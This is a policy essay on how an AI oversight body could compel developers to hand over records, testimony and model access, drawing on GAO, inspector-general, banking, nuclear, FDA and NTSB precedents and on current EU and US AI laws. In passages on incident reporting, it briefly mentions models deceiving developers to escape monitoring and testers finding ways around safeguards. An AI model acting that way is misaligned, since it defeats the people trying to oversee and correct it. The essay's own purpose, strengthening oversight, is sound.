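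The GAO's separate audit of how DOGE handled government data covered six agencies and took 18 months. Four agencies gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage at all (Bracken, 2026, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*). One of the four, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI. When the GAO did get access, it found that the Treasury had let a DOGE employee into the government's payment systems without following its own security rules, the Daily Herald reported in May 2026.

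Some agencies have refused because the request for an audit came from a ranking member, which at present means a Democrat. The GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, described these refusals at a staff meeting in May 2026, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*. The legal argument is weak because the statute lets the Comptroller General evaluate any government programme on his or her own initiative, whoever suggested it. But refusing may be politically shrewd. The energy inquiry also began with two ranking members, and Bates held the lack of formal support from Congress against the GAO. An AI oversight body's statute should state plainly that its right to records does not depend on who asked for the inquiry.

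For much of 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau refused to cooperate with auditors on a study that Democrats had requested. The auditors had to piece together their findings from public court filings, official notices and press releases.

These cases do not show that access has collapsed. Emmanuelli Perez told NOTUS in June 2026 that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need", and in August a spokeswoman said the "vast majority" of agencies were still cooperating. The GAO does not count how many of its audits run into access problems, so nobody can check those statements against figures.

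The problem predates Trump. In its annual report for 2024, the GAO complained that the Biden administration's Education Department had "regularly delayed" information the GAO was entitled to by law. Members of Congress had to intervene before the GAO could finish its work on the botched launch of a new student aid form. In a separate review that began in 2024, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders the GAO approached would speak to its auditors.

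The GAO does not appear to have sued over any of the recent refusals, and no congressional committee seems to have issued a subpoena on its behalf. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still urging Congress to start issuing subpoenas. A private watchdog group has got further with its lawsuit for DOGE records, which the Supreme Court agreed to hear in October, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026). The GAO complained in 2003 that citizens could enforce their rights to information better than it could, and that complaint looks even stronger now.

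### Why delay pays

An agency can refuse the GAO for a long time with almost no consequences. At least 40 days must pass between the demand letter and a lawsuit. The Cheney case then spent more than nine months in court without a decision on the records, and the House members who sued in 2017 were in litigation for over five years, longer than a four-year presidential term.

An agency that loses in court only has to produce the record it owed at the start. Section 716 imposes no fine for lateness, and contempt applies only to someone who disobeys the court's order. The agency also gains from the delay, because the report arrives too late to affect the decisions it covers.

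The GAO, by contrast, has a lot to lose by suing. A suit takes lawyers and years of work, and another defeat on standing would end whatever deterrent effect its power to sue still has. The GAO also needs the agencies it might sue to cooperate on other audits. In 2003 it explained that it would not have sued Cheney without a written request from at least one full Senate committee. If it still follows that practice, it can sue only when a committee chair is willing to confront the administration. Few chairs are willing when the president's party controls both chambers, as it did throughout 2025 and 2026.

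Cheney's lawyer argued that Congress had other ways to get the information, such as refusing to act on the president's energy proposals. The Education Department's case suggests that such political pressure sometimes works. But it is weakest when Congress and the president are allies, and in 2024 Republicans controlled the House and had strong reasons to pursue a Democratic administration.

An AI oversight body with a similarly weak remedy would probably still get access for routine tests, since developers have little to gain from refusing it. Refusals are more likely after an accident or when the company's own tests have gone badly. By the time a court rules, the company may already have replaced the model.

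### Remedies for delay

An AI body that sued a company would avoid some of the GAO's difficulties. When an executive agency enforces a statute against a private firm, the government is the plaintiff and standing is rarely a problem. Standing could be a problem if Congress put the body in the legislative branch, like the GAO, and the body sued a department over its use of AI. A body inside the Commerce Department would also struggle to sue that department, because American courts are reluctant to hear suits between parts of the executive branch. Its main remedy against the department would be to tell Congress and the public.

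For disputes with developers, a statute could require the court to rule within 30 days and any appeal court within another 30. Congress has set such limits before, giving appeal courts 30 days to decide appeals by witnesses jailed for refusing to testify. The limits should bind the parties as well. In the Cheney case, the two sides jointly asked for a longer schedule, and the written arguments took more than four months. A judge in a hurry may misjudge a complicated claim about trade secrets, but until there is time for a fuller hearing, the judge could order the company to let the oversight body read the record without copying it. If the developer also had to reply within ten working days, the first ruling would come in about six weeks.

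The body should also be able to sue through its own lawyers. The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, so an Attorney General who wanted to protect a developer could decline to bring the case. The GAO does not have this problem, because section 716 lets the Comptroller General choose the lawyer. The *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* likewise lets the Comptroller General use "attorneys of his own selection" to sue for the release of money that the executive branch has unlawfully withheld. An AI body with the same freedom might take positions in court that conflict with the Justice Department's, but limiting the authority to disputes over access would keep that risk small.

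Section 716 leaves it to the GAO to sue, so if nobody acts, the agency keeps the record. An AI oversight statute could remove the benefit of ignoring a demand by making the record due on the deadline unless the developer had already gone to court. In court, the developer would have to persuade a judge that it was entitled to refuse.

A legislature could go further and let the body draw conclusions from a refusal. The GAO could then have treated DOGE staff as untrained until the White House produced the records. This would mean little beyond worse publicity for a government office, but it could change a developer's legal obligations. If a company withheld the results of its tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the body could presume that the model had failed and require the corresponding safeguards. The company could end the presumption at any time by producing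 the results. The body would have to say publicly that it was presuming a danger it had not found. The rule would not help with records that the body did not know existed.

An AI oversight body should publish refusals automatically. Section 716 says the Comptroller General "may" report a refusal but does not require it, which leaves room for private bargaining. At the May meeting, GAO leaders told staff to consider narrowing their requests to accommodate reluctant agencies, while keeping track of deadlines. That is sensible for an office with a weak remedy, but it also rewards the agencies that resist. An AI body could be required to publish a notice on the day a deadline passes, giving the type of record, the date of the request and the developer's reason for refusing. Its head then couldn't keep a refusal quiet in exchange for better relations with the developer.

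Publicity does little to sway an organisation that is proud of refusing. The budget office itself published its general counsel's letter attacking the GAO's requests as "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive". A developer's customers, insurers and investors may take a refusal more seriously, but a company with bad enough test results would still rather be embarrassed by refusing than disclose them. Only a court order or a penalty is likely to make it comply.

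## Subpoenas, inspections and penalties against private companies

When a company will not hand over documents, an American agency usually sends it an administrative subpoena. The agency needs no judge's permission to issue one, but only a court can punish the company for ignoring it. Congress has to grant the power by statute. In a report to Congress in the early 2000s, the Department of Justice counted about 335 subpoena powers across the executive branch. Some of the statutes granting these powers gave the agency no clear way to enforce its demands.

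### From demand to contempt

A disputed subpoena usually goes through these stages.

1. The agency tells the company what to produce and by when. The company can negotiate, or ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand.
2. If the company does not comply, the agency applies to a federal district court. Some agencies can apply directly. Others must go through the Justice Department, whose lawyers check the subpoena and may decline to bring the case.
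3. The judge orders the company to explain why the court should not enforce the subpoena. There is normally no trial, and the company has to show good reason before it gets an evidence hearing.
4. If the explanation fails, the judge orders the company to comply. The company can appeal at once.
5. If the company still refuses, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose penalties.

The courts have made the third stage hard for companies to win. In *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected newspaper publishers' objections to a demand for their records under the federal wage law. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protected the publishers at most from demands that were too vague or too broad.

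In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law, provided that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the information is reasonably relevant. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and some years later it demanded detailed reports to check that they had. It had no evidence that anyone had disobeyed, and two companies called the demand a fishing expedition.

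Courts also ask whether the agency already has the information, whether it followed its own procedures and whether compliance would be unduly burdensome. Gestiehr (2023), in *The Push to Grow the Capacity of Inspectors General*, notes that the recipient has to prove that a subpoena is unreasonable and rarely succeeds. Judges accept an agency's view of what is relevant unless it is obviously wrong.

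An AI oversight body with subpoena power could demand the safety tests of a model that nobody had complained about. The demand would be open to challenge, however, because the inquiry must fall within the body's authority. If its statute provided only for voluntary evaluations, a developer could argue that the body had no authority to conduct a compulsory inquiry.

A company can gain time by challenging an order in court, even if it expects to lose. On 2 September 1947, the Federal Trade Commission gave salt companies 30 days to file reports. The companies won in two lower courts, and the Supreme Court did not rule against them until February 1950, 29 months after the order. The statutory penalty of $100 a day would have cost each company less than $90,000 over the whole period.

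Cases that never reach the Supreme Court can also be slow. In September 2023 Elon Musk failed to appear for testimony that the Securities and Exchange Commission had subpoenaed about his purchases of Twitter shares. The commission sued in October, won before a magistrate judge in February 2024 and won again before a district judge in May. Musk missed another appointment in September 2024 and testified that October, more than a year late. The judge declined to punish him because he had by then testified and offered to pay $2,923 for the government lawyers' wasted trip. Most recipients probably comply without a lawsuit, but a developer with a damaging test result has a reason to resist as these recipients did.

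### Documents from outsiders, but seldom testimony

Inspectors general can subpoena documents, data and physical objects from people and companies outside the federal government. Serving federal employees must answer their requests without a subpoena. But most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from anyone else, including officials who have just resigned, as the Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) explains.

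Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, complained in Government Executive's *Inspectors General Seek Subpoena Power, Authority to Probe DoJ Prosecutors* (2017) that employees "conveniently retire on the eve" of questioning. He told Connecticut Public in 2021 that people had resigned a few hours before an interview. His Senate testimony that year, *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, reports that in more than a tenth of the misconduct cases pending at the FBI's disciplinary office in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, the employee left before the process ended.

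The same testimony describes two better-known refusals. Jeff Sessions, a former Attorney General, refused to be interviewed about the "zero tolerance" policy on illegal immigration. Steve Penny, a former president of USA Gymnastics, refused a second interview about the FBI's handling of sexual abuse allegations against the team's doctor, Larry Nassar. By then, investigators had learned more about Penny's dealings with a senior FBI agent and a possible conflict of interest.

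Investigators can sometimes reach a finding without a witness's testimony. Doyle (2021), in *IGs seek subpoena clout*, compares two cases. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the inspector general declared an inquiry into the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, inconclusive because he resigned before his interview. At the Interior Department, a former aide refused to talk about a political appointee, but investigators still had enough evidence to find that the appointee had broken an ethics pledge.

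Congress has let a few watchdogs compel testimony. The Defense Department's inspector general got the power in 2009 and, Horowitz told the Senate, has used it sparingly. The inspector general for Veterans Affairs got it in June 2022 and had issued two testimonial subpoenas by the end of September. That power was due to expire in May 2025, and a bill to extend it was before Congress that year.

The Justice Department objects to a wider power on the grounds that an inspector general's interview could damage a criminal case. The questions may reveal to a suspect what investigators know. The defence can more easily discredit a witness whose account at trial differs slightly from the one they gave an inspector general. Prosecutors may also be unable to use answers that a witness gives in return for a promise of immunity.

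Congress has met this objection by requiring inspectors general to notify the Attorney General. The Defense Department's inspector general must then wait seven days before issuing a testimonial subpoena. The Veterans Affairs inspector general must wait ten, and cannot proceed if the Attorney General objects in writing that the subpoena would interfere with an ongoing investigation. A 2021 House bill to extend the power to other inspectors general would also have required a panel of three inspectors general to approve each subpoena. Heckman reported for Federal News Network that inspectors general would have needed the Justice Department's Civil Division to enforce a subpoena, which would have given the Attorney General further influence.

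Critics still objected despite those safeguards. Representative James Comer, a Republican, warned that inspectors general appointed by one president could use the power to harass the previous president's officials, who would have to pay their own lawyers. Bauer and Goldsmith (2021), in *Inspector General Reform on the Table*, agreed that refusals often obstructed investigations, but noted that inspectors general had done excellent work without the power and that Congress and the press could fill the gaps. They suggested starting with a rule that the Attorney General must approve each subpoena and explain any refusal to Congress. The House passed its bill although 182 Republicans voted against it, but the testimony provision never became law.

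An AI oversight body needs the power to compel testimony more than an inspector general does. An inspector general without that power can still question the agency's current employees. A developer's employees have no general duty to talk to a government official, so without the power the body could not make anyone at the company explain a decision. It also could not rely on the press for the missing information, since many of the relevant facts never become known outside the company.

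Comer's point about legal fees applies here too. A young safety researcher may have to choose between an expensive lawyer and a free one from the company, whose interests may differ from hers. The body could pay for independent advice up to a fixed sum. An Attorney General's veto would be riskier here than it is for inspectors general, because the government might use it to shield a favoured developer. A statute could limit the veto to active criminal investigations, end it after 60 days unless a judge extended it, and require the body to report each use to the legislature.

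### Inspectors with a standing right of entry

In some dangerous industries, inspectors have a right of access before any dispute begins.

National banks must open all their affairs to federal examiners, who can question officers under oath. Examiners normally conduct an on-site examination every 12 to 18 months, and at the largest banks teams of them work all year. They do not need to suspect wrongdoing, so a request for documents does not mean the bank is accused of anything. Obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can also examine outside firms that do a bank's computing or bookkeeping, which would be a useful precedent for examining the cloud companies that developers use to train models.

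Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though Federal Reserve supervisors could inspect it. The Federal Reserve's own review found that they had 31 open warnings about the bank at the time but had not forced it to fix the problems quickly enough.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each working nuclear power plant. The plant's owner must give them office space and let them move around as freely as its own staff. Employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A similar ban on warnings at an AI company would make it harder for staff to pause a risky experiment or alter records before a visit.

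Inspectors who spend years at one company may come to think like its managers, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long they stay at a plant. The greater risk of capture may be at headquarters. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had let the plant postpone a safety inspection largely to spare its owner the cost, but the commission's chairman disputed this. An AI body should rotate its inspectors and record who overrules them and why.

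US drug law penalizes companies that obstruct inspections. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter a factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice, and can take samples. Refusing them entry is a criminal offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove that anything was wrong inside. Since 2012 the law has also treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection. The company then cannot lawfully sell the drug in the United States, even if nothing is wrong with it. A company that delays an inspection therefore loses sales, whereas an agency that delays the GAO loses nothing. An equivalent rule for AI would suspend permission to release or keep selling a model while its developer obstructed an inspection. The rule would have less effect on a model used only inside the company, unless it also suspended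 internal use.

When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates an accident, its staff can enter the site, examine records, subpoena witnesses, and test aircraft parts however they choose. The board cannot fine anyone or write safety rules, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it somewhat easier for companies to be frank, and the board can say what went wrong without working out who should pay. The government modelled the Cyber Safety Review Board on it but never gave the new board subpoena power.

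Even the transport board depends heavily on cooperation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the 25 members of the team that worked on the aircraft's doors. Boeing supplied the list soon after the hearing. The board could have subpoenaed the names much earlier, and it lost time by waiting. An AI oversight body with subpoena power should not wait two months to use it.

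### Limits on compelled access

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 in 2015, would make it difficult to copy the drug inspector's right of entry in full. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck the rule down because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing arrest. It added that a simple administrative subpoena would have been enough, and that police could guard a register while an objection was pending if they feared the owner would alter it.

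The Court exempts closely regulated industries from this requirement, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Lower courts have generally treated drug manufacturing as another. The *Patel* majority stressed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. The government could argue that advanced AI does pose such a risk. But AI companies lack the long history of close regulation that gun dealers and mines have, so a legislature would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

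A safer law would let inspectors ask for entry and, if the company refused, get a warrant the same day without telling the company when they would return. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety inspections, the Supreme Court required a warrant but did not require evidence of a violation. An agency can get a warrant by showing that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan. An AI oversight body could publish such a plan, for example to visit every large developer four times a year on dates it kept secret.

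Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. As Gestiehr explains, an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate the employee. An individual witness may still refuse to answer questions that could lead to prosecution. A government body can then offer immunity, which might upset prosecutors, or treat the silence as evidence in a civil or administrative case. Few AI safety researchers would have to fear prosecution unless the legislature made many safety failures crimes, which could make witnesses less willing to talk.

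A company can try to keep an accident investigation confidential by having its lawyers commission it and then claiming legal privilege over the report. Capital One tried this after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed one for business reasons anyway. A statute could settle the question for AI by requiring developers to investigate serious incidents and file the findings. It could also copy a banking rule under which a company that shows a privileged document to its regulator does not lose the privilege against anyone else. Without that rule, a cautious lawyer would have good reason to advise against sharing.

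Trade secrecy is mainly an objection to publication. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep a trade secret and then reveals it. An oversight body can avoid most of this risk by keeping trade secrets confidential, and a judge enforcing a subpoena can restrict who sees the material.

Developers might also claim that a duty to report violates their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report publicly on how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the judges thought it forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Requiring developers to hand over existing test results confidentially looks much more likely to survive a challenge than requiring them to publish an essay on how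 dangerous a model is. The courts have not settled how to treat a confidential risk assessment, which falls between the two, so a statute should require measurements and logs first, and opinions only where necessary.

### What an AI overseer would have to reach

An AI body would need more than one of these instruments.

| What the body must reach | Instrument that fits | Problem to plan for |
|---|---|---|
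| Internal test results | A duty to file routine results, with a subpoena for the rest | The company may never have written up a bad result |
| Models used only inside the company | A duty to notify the body, and standing access for inspectors | The body cannot subpoena a model it does not know about |
| Model access deep enough for testing | A statutory right to run tests on the developer's systems | A document subpoena covers only material that already exists |
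| Training and incident logs | A duty to keep them, then inspection or subpoena | Automatic deletion |
| Safety staff | Interviews in private, and compelled testimony that also covers former staff | The company's lawyers may ask to sit in |
| Cloud providers | A subpoena for billing and usage records, and a right to examine contractors, as in banking | Privacy law restricts access to customers' stored data |

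Cloud providers could be especially useful because they have less reason than developers to hide anything. A developer can conceal a large training run from an inspector more easily than from the company that bills it for the computers. Under American privacy law, investigators can subpoena basic customer and payment records from a cloud provider, but they generally need a court order or a warrant for more detailed material. An AI statute should specify which usage records the body can subpoena. If a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider would hold these records, so the body would need to inspect the data centres itself.

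#### The right to run tests

A developer could comply with every document subpoena without ever letting the oversight body query its model. Document subpoenas cover records and objects, but they do not oblige a company to run a new experiment or to provide engineers and computers for someone else's experiment. Seizing the model's weights would not solve the problem, even if the body could keep them safe, because a large model needs specialised hardware and software to run.

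The public version of a model is also a poor guide to its dangers, because filters block many harmful requests. Testers need to know what the model could do if someone removed those filters, so they may need a version without them. They may also need permission to train the model further on a small set of examples, as an attacker might, and access to the reasoning it produces before it answers. They need enough computing time to repeat a test hundreds of times, because a model may behave dangerously only occasionally.

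The transport board's power to decide how to test wreckage is the closest precedent for a power to test AI models. An AI statute could let the body "examine, operate and test" any model a developer holds, including unreleased ones, and make the developer provide the computing and technical help. The developer should not see the questions in advance or keep them afterwards, since it could train its next model to pass them. If the tests run on the developer's own machines, the questions are harder to keep secret, so the body would need a sealed-off part of the system and a ban on recording the tests.

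Developers will object to the cost and to the real risk that a model without safeguards escapes or is stolen. A court could settle disputes about a particular test, but the statute should put the burden on the developer to propose an equally informative alternative.

#### Preservation and daily penalties

The Boeing investigation also shows why a duty to keep records has to exist before anyone asks for them. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the aircraft's door panel in September 2023, four months before the accident. Boeing could not find records of the work, and by the time investigators asked for security camera footage, newer recordings had overwritten it. Under federal law, destroying records to obstruct an investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but deleting them on a routine schedule does not break that law.

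AI companies can lose evidence in the same way, because detailed records of what a model did during training or on internal tasks take up a lot of storage. A statute could require developers to keep training records, test results and logs of internal use for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and to stop deleting anything relevant as soon as they learn of a serious incident. The rule should not cover ordinary customers' chats unless an incident involves them. In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, and the company objected that this violated its users' privacy.

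A penalty for each day of delay can discourage a company from waiting for a court order, but only if it is large enough to notice. The salt companies' $100 a day was too small. Under European Union competition law, the Commission can charge a firm that withholds information up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, that would be as much as $5 million a day. A regulator can also restrict a company's business. The Federal Maritime Commission told the Justice Department that it could suspend a shipping line's published rates if the line failed to supply information, and then charge it up to $50,000 for each shipment it carried under the suspended rates.

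Heavy penalties can also deter a company from making a legitimate objection. In 2008 the American government threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day for resisting a secret demand for its users' data, and Yahoo complied while its appeal was still pending. Courts have held since *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties may not be so severe that nobody dares to challenge a law. An AI statute could suspend the daily fine when a developer goes to court before the deadline, and restore it from the first day if the judge finds that the objection had no reasonable basis. The oversight body might also have to go to federal court to collect the fines, possibly before a jury, because the Supreme Court limited agencies' power to impose penalties themselves in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

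## What AI oversight bodies can demand from developers now

As of early December 2026, the European Union has the only AI oversight body that can demand a developer's records, test its models and seek a fine if the developer refuses. The British and American institutes rely on voluntary agreements with companies. American state laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

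| Body or law | What it can demand | From whom | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Documents, other information and access to models | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Set in each request | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AISI | Nothing | – | – | None |
| CAISI | Nothing beyond what a company has agreed to | Companies with agreements | As agreed | None |
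| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks of using models internally | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps); summaries only from those with yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days for most incidents, 24 hours if lives are in danger, and every three months for summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, for the higher-revenue group only |
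| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |

### The European AI Office

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to enforce that duty on 2 August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but they did not change the date when enforcement began.

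Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the documentation and any further information it needs to check that a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents are not enough or to investigate a danger serious enough to affect the whole EU. The developer must provide access through a programming interface or by other technical means, and the office can ask for source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

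Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, blocks a test or supplies misleading information. For a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $1.1 billion.

These powers have gaps. The articles do not expressly let the office enter a company's premises or question its employees under oath, as bank examiners can. Before testing a model, the office must consult a board of national representatives and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could delay the test. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act applies to models placed on the EU market, so a company could argue that it does not have to answer questions about a model it uses only internally.

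Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the office.

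### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers above its revenue threshold must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

California's SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer must report losing control of a model, or the theft of a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. The developer is the first to judge whether those conditions are met, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no power under SB 53 to demand the logs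 and check. California's Attorney General has a general power to issue investigative subpoenas, which could fill some of this gap, but the Office would have to persuade the Attorney General to use it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The act still gives developers much less time to report an incident than California's law does. It also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

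Illinois followed in the spring of 2026 with SB 315, a safety bill for the most advanced models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that SB 315 passed shortly before a draft federal bill appeared in June. The sponsors of the resulting federal bill treat SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws and want to override all three.

On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed going further by requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

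### What voluntary access has delivered

At the AI safety summit of November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had let the British institute do anything close to that. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

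Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, also before release. They cautioned that their time and resources were limited. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies in August 2024, and it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

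Some of this access went deeper than a typical statute would require. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI gave the British testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and let them read the private reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them that worked on almost any harmful request.

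Both companies had an interest in showing that cooperation works, but they admitted embarrassing flaws, so their accounts are fairly believable. The accounts are less informative about what the companies declined to share.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking an international safety pledge, and TIME reported that the institute had received the model only after the public did. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The pledge carried no penalty, and nobody had the authority to rule on the dispute.

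The interruption of September 2026 was different because the pressure came from a government. It lasted 17 days, and a developer can release a model in less time than that.

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking permission, because anyone may download it. But it cannot get the training records or internal test results that way, and the leading American developers do not release the weights of their best models.

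### The case for cooperation and light duties

Supporters of the voluntary approach can point to the flaws that OpenAI fixed in a day. The government's testers and the company's engineers were trying to solve the same problem, and nobody had to argue about whether a request was lawful. If a statute listed what developers had to hand over, a developer's lawyers might treat the list as a maximum and want to attend every conversation. A testing institute could then get less useful information despite having more legal rights.

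The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements. A few days before the draft federal bill appeared in June 2026, the president signed an executive order to set one up, according to Roll Call.

Members of Congress who favour limited duties focus instead on who has to bear them. A press release from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says that rules tied to large investments in AI let smaller companies spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape". In the same release, Representative Scott Peters supports uniform national standards in place of different rules in fifty states. These are reasonable arguments for exempting small companies and having one federal law, but neither is a reason to let a company that spends billions on AI refuse a government's questions.

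An overseer can read a developer's test results before experts agree on the best test, and reading them is one way to develop a better one. The lack of settled methods is therefore a much stronger objection to requiring a pass mark than to granting a right to see records. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the most important requirements in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. A legislature that orders audits before anyone knows how to conduct them may get mostly paperwork.

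The main weakness of voluntary access is that a developer can withdraw it when the news is bad. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies argue that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also accuse developers of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models. These groups want much stricter regulation, but their point about withdrawal matches the Justice Department inspector general's experience with the FBI.

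A legal right would not have to end cooperation between developers and testing institutes. The National Transportation Safety Board has subpoena power and still receives cooperation. A developer could keep giving an institute more than the law required, and the institute could use its legal right if the developer stopped cooperating.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and reports

Congress has not yet given any AI body a right of this kind. Its most detailed proposal is H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and receive the reports.

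The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
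| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit, registration, and a summary every three months of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

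The bottom tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded startup with no revenue would still have to report incidents. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds. Training methods keep improving, and a developer may soon be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Congress would have to amend the law to cover that developer.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does. It covers any loss of control of a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, whether or not someone gets hurt. It also covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, with roughly the same limits as in California. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts too, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer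 must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

An incident report only has to give the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it involved a model in internal use, so a developer could comply in three sentences. The Under Secretary could and should require more by regulation, such as a timeline, the relevant logs and the names of the people who handled the incident.

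The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so they will start sooner for a company that monitors its models carefully than for one that does not. Requiring developers to monitor models in internal use would reduce the advantage of not monitoring, and the Under Secretary might be able to include this duty in the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

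Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, $1 million is 1 percent of a day's revenue. The Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, would have to sue to collect the penalty.

### Does the bill give the government power to investigate?

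Critics of the bill complain that it contains no subpoena power and no power to investigate. They are right about subpoenas. The text also has no right of entry, no power to question witnesses and no general power to demand documents. But it does give the Under Secretary some ways to get information, mostly from the largest companies:

- When a developer redacts a public report on a model, it must send the Under Secretary the full version.
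- At any time, the Under Secretary can require a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment, for example after an incident, or to check earlier findings.
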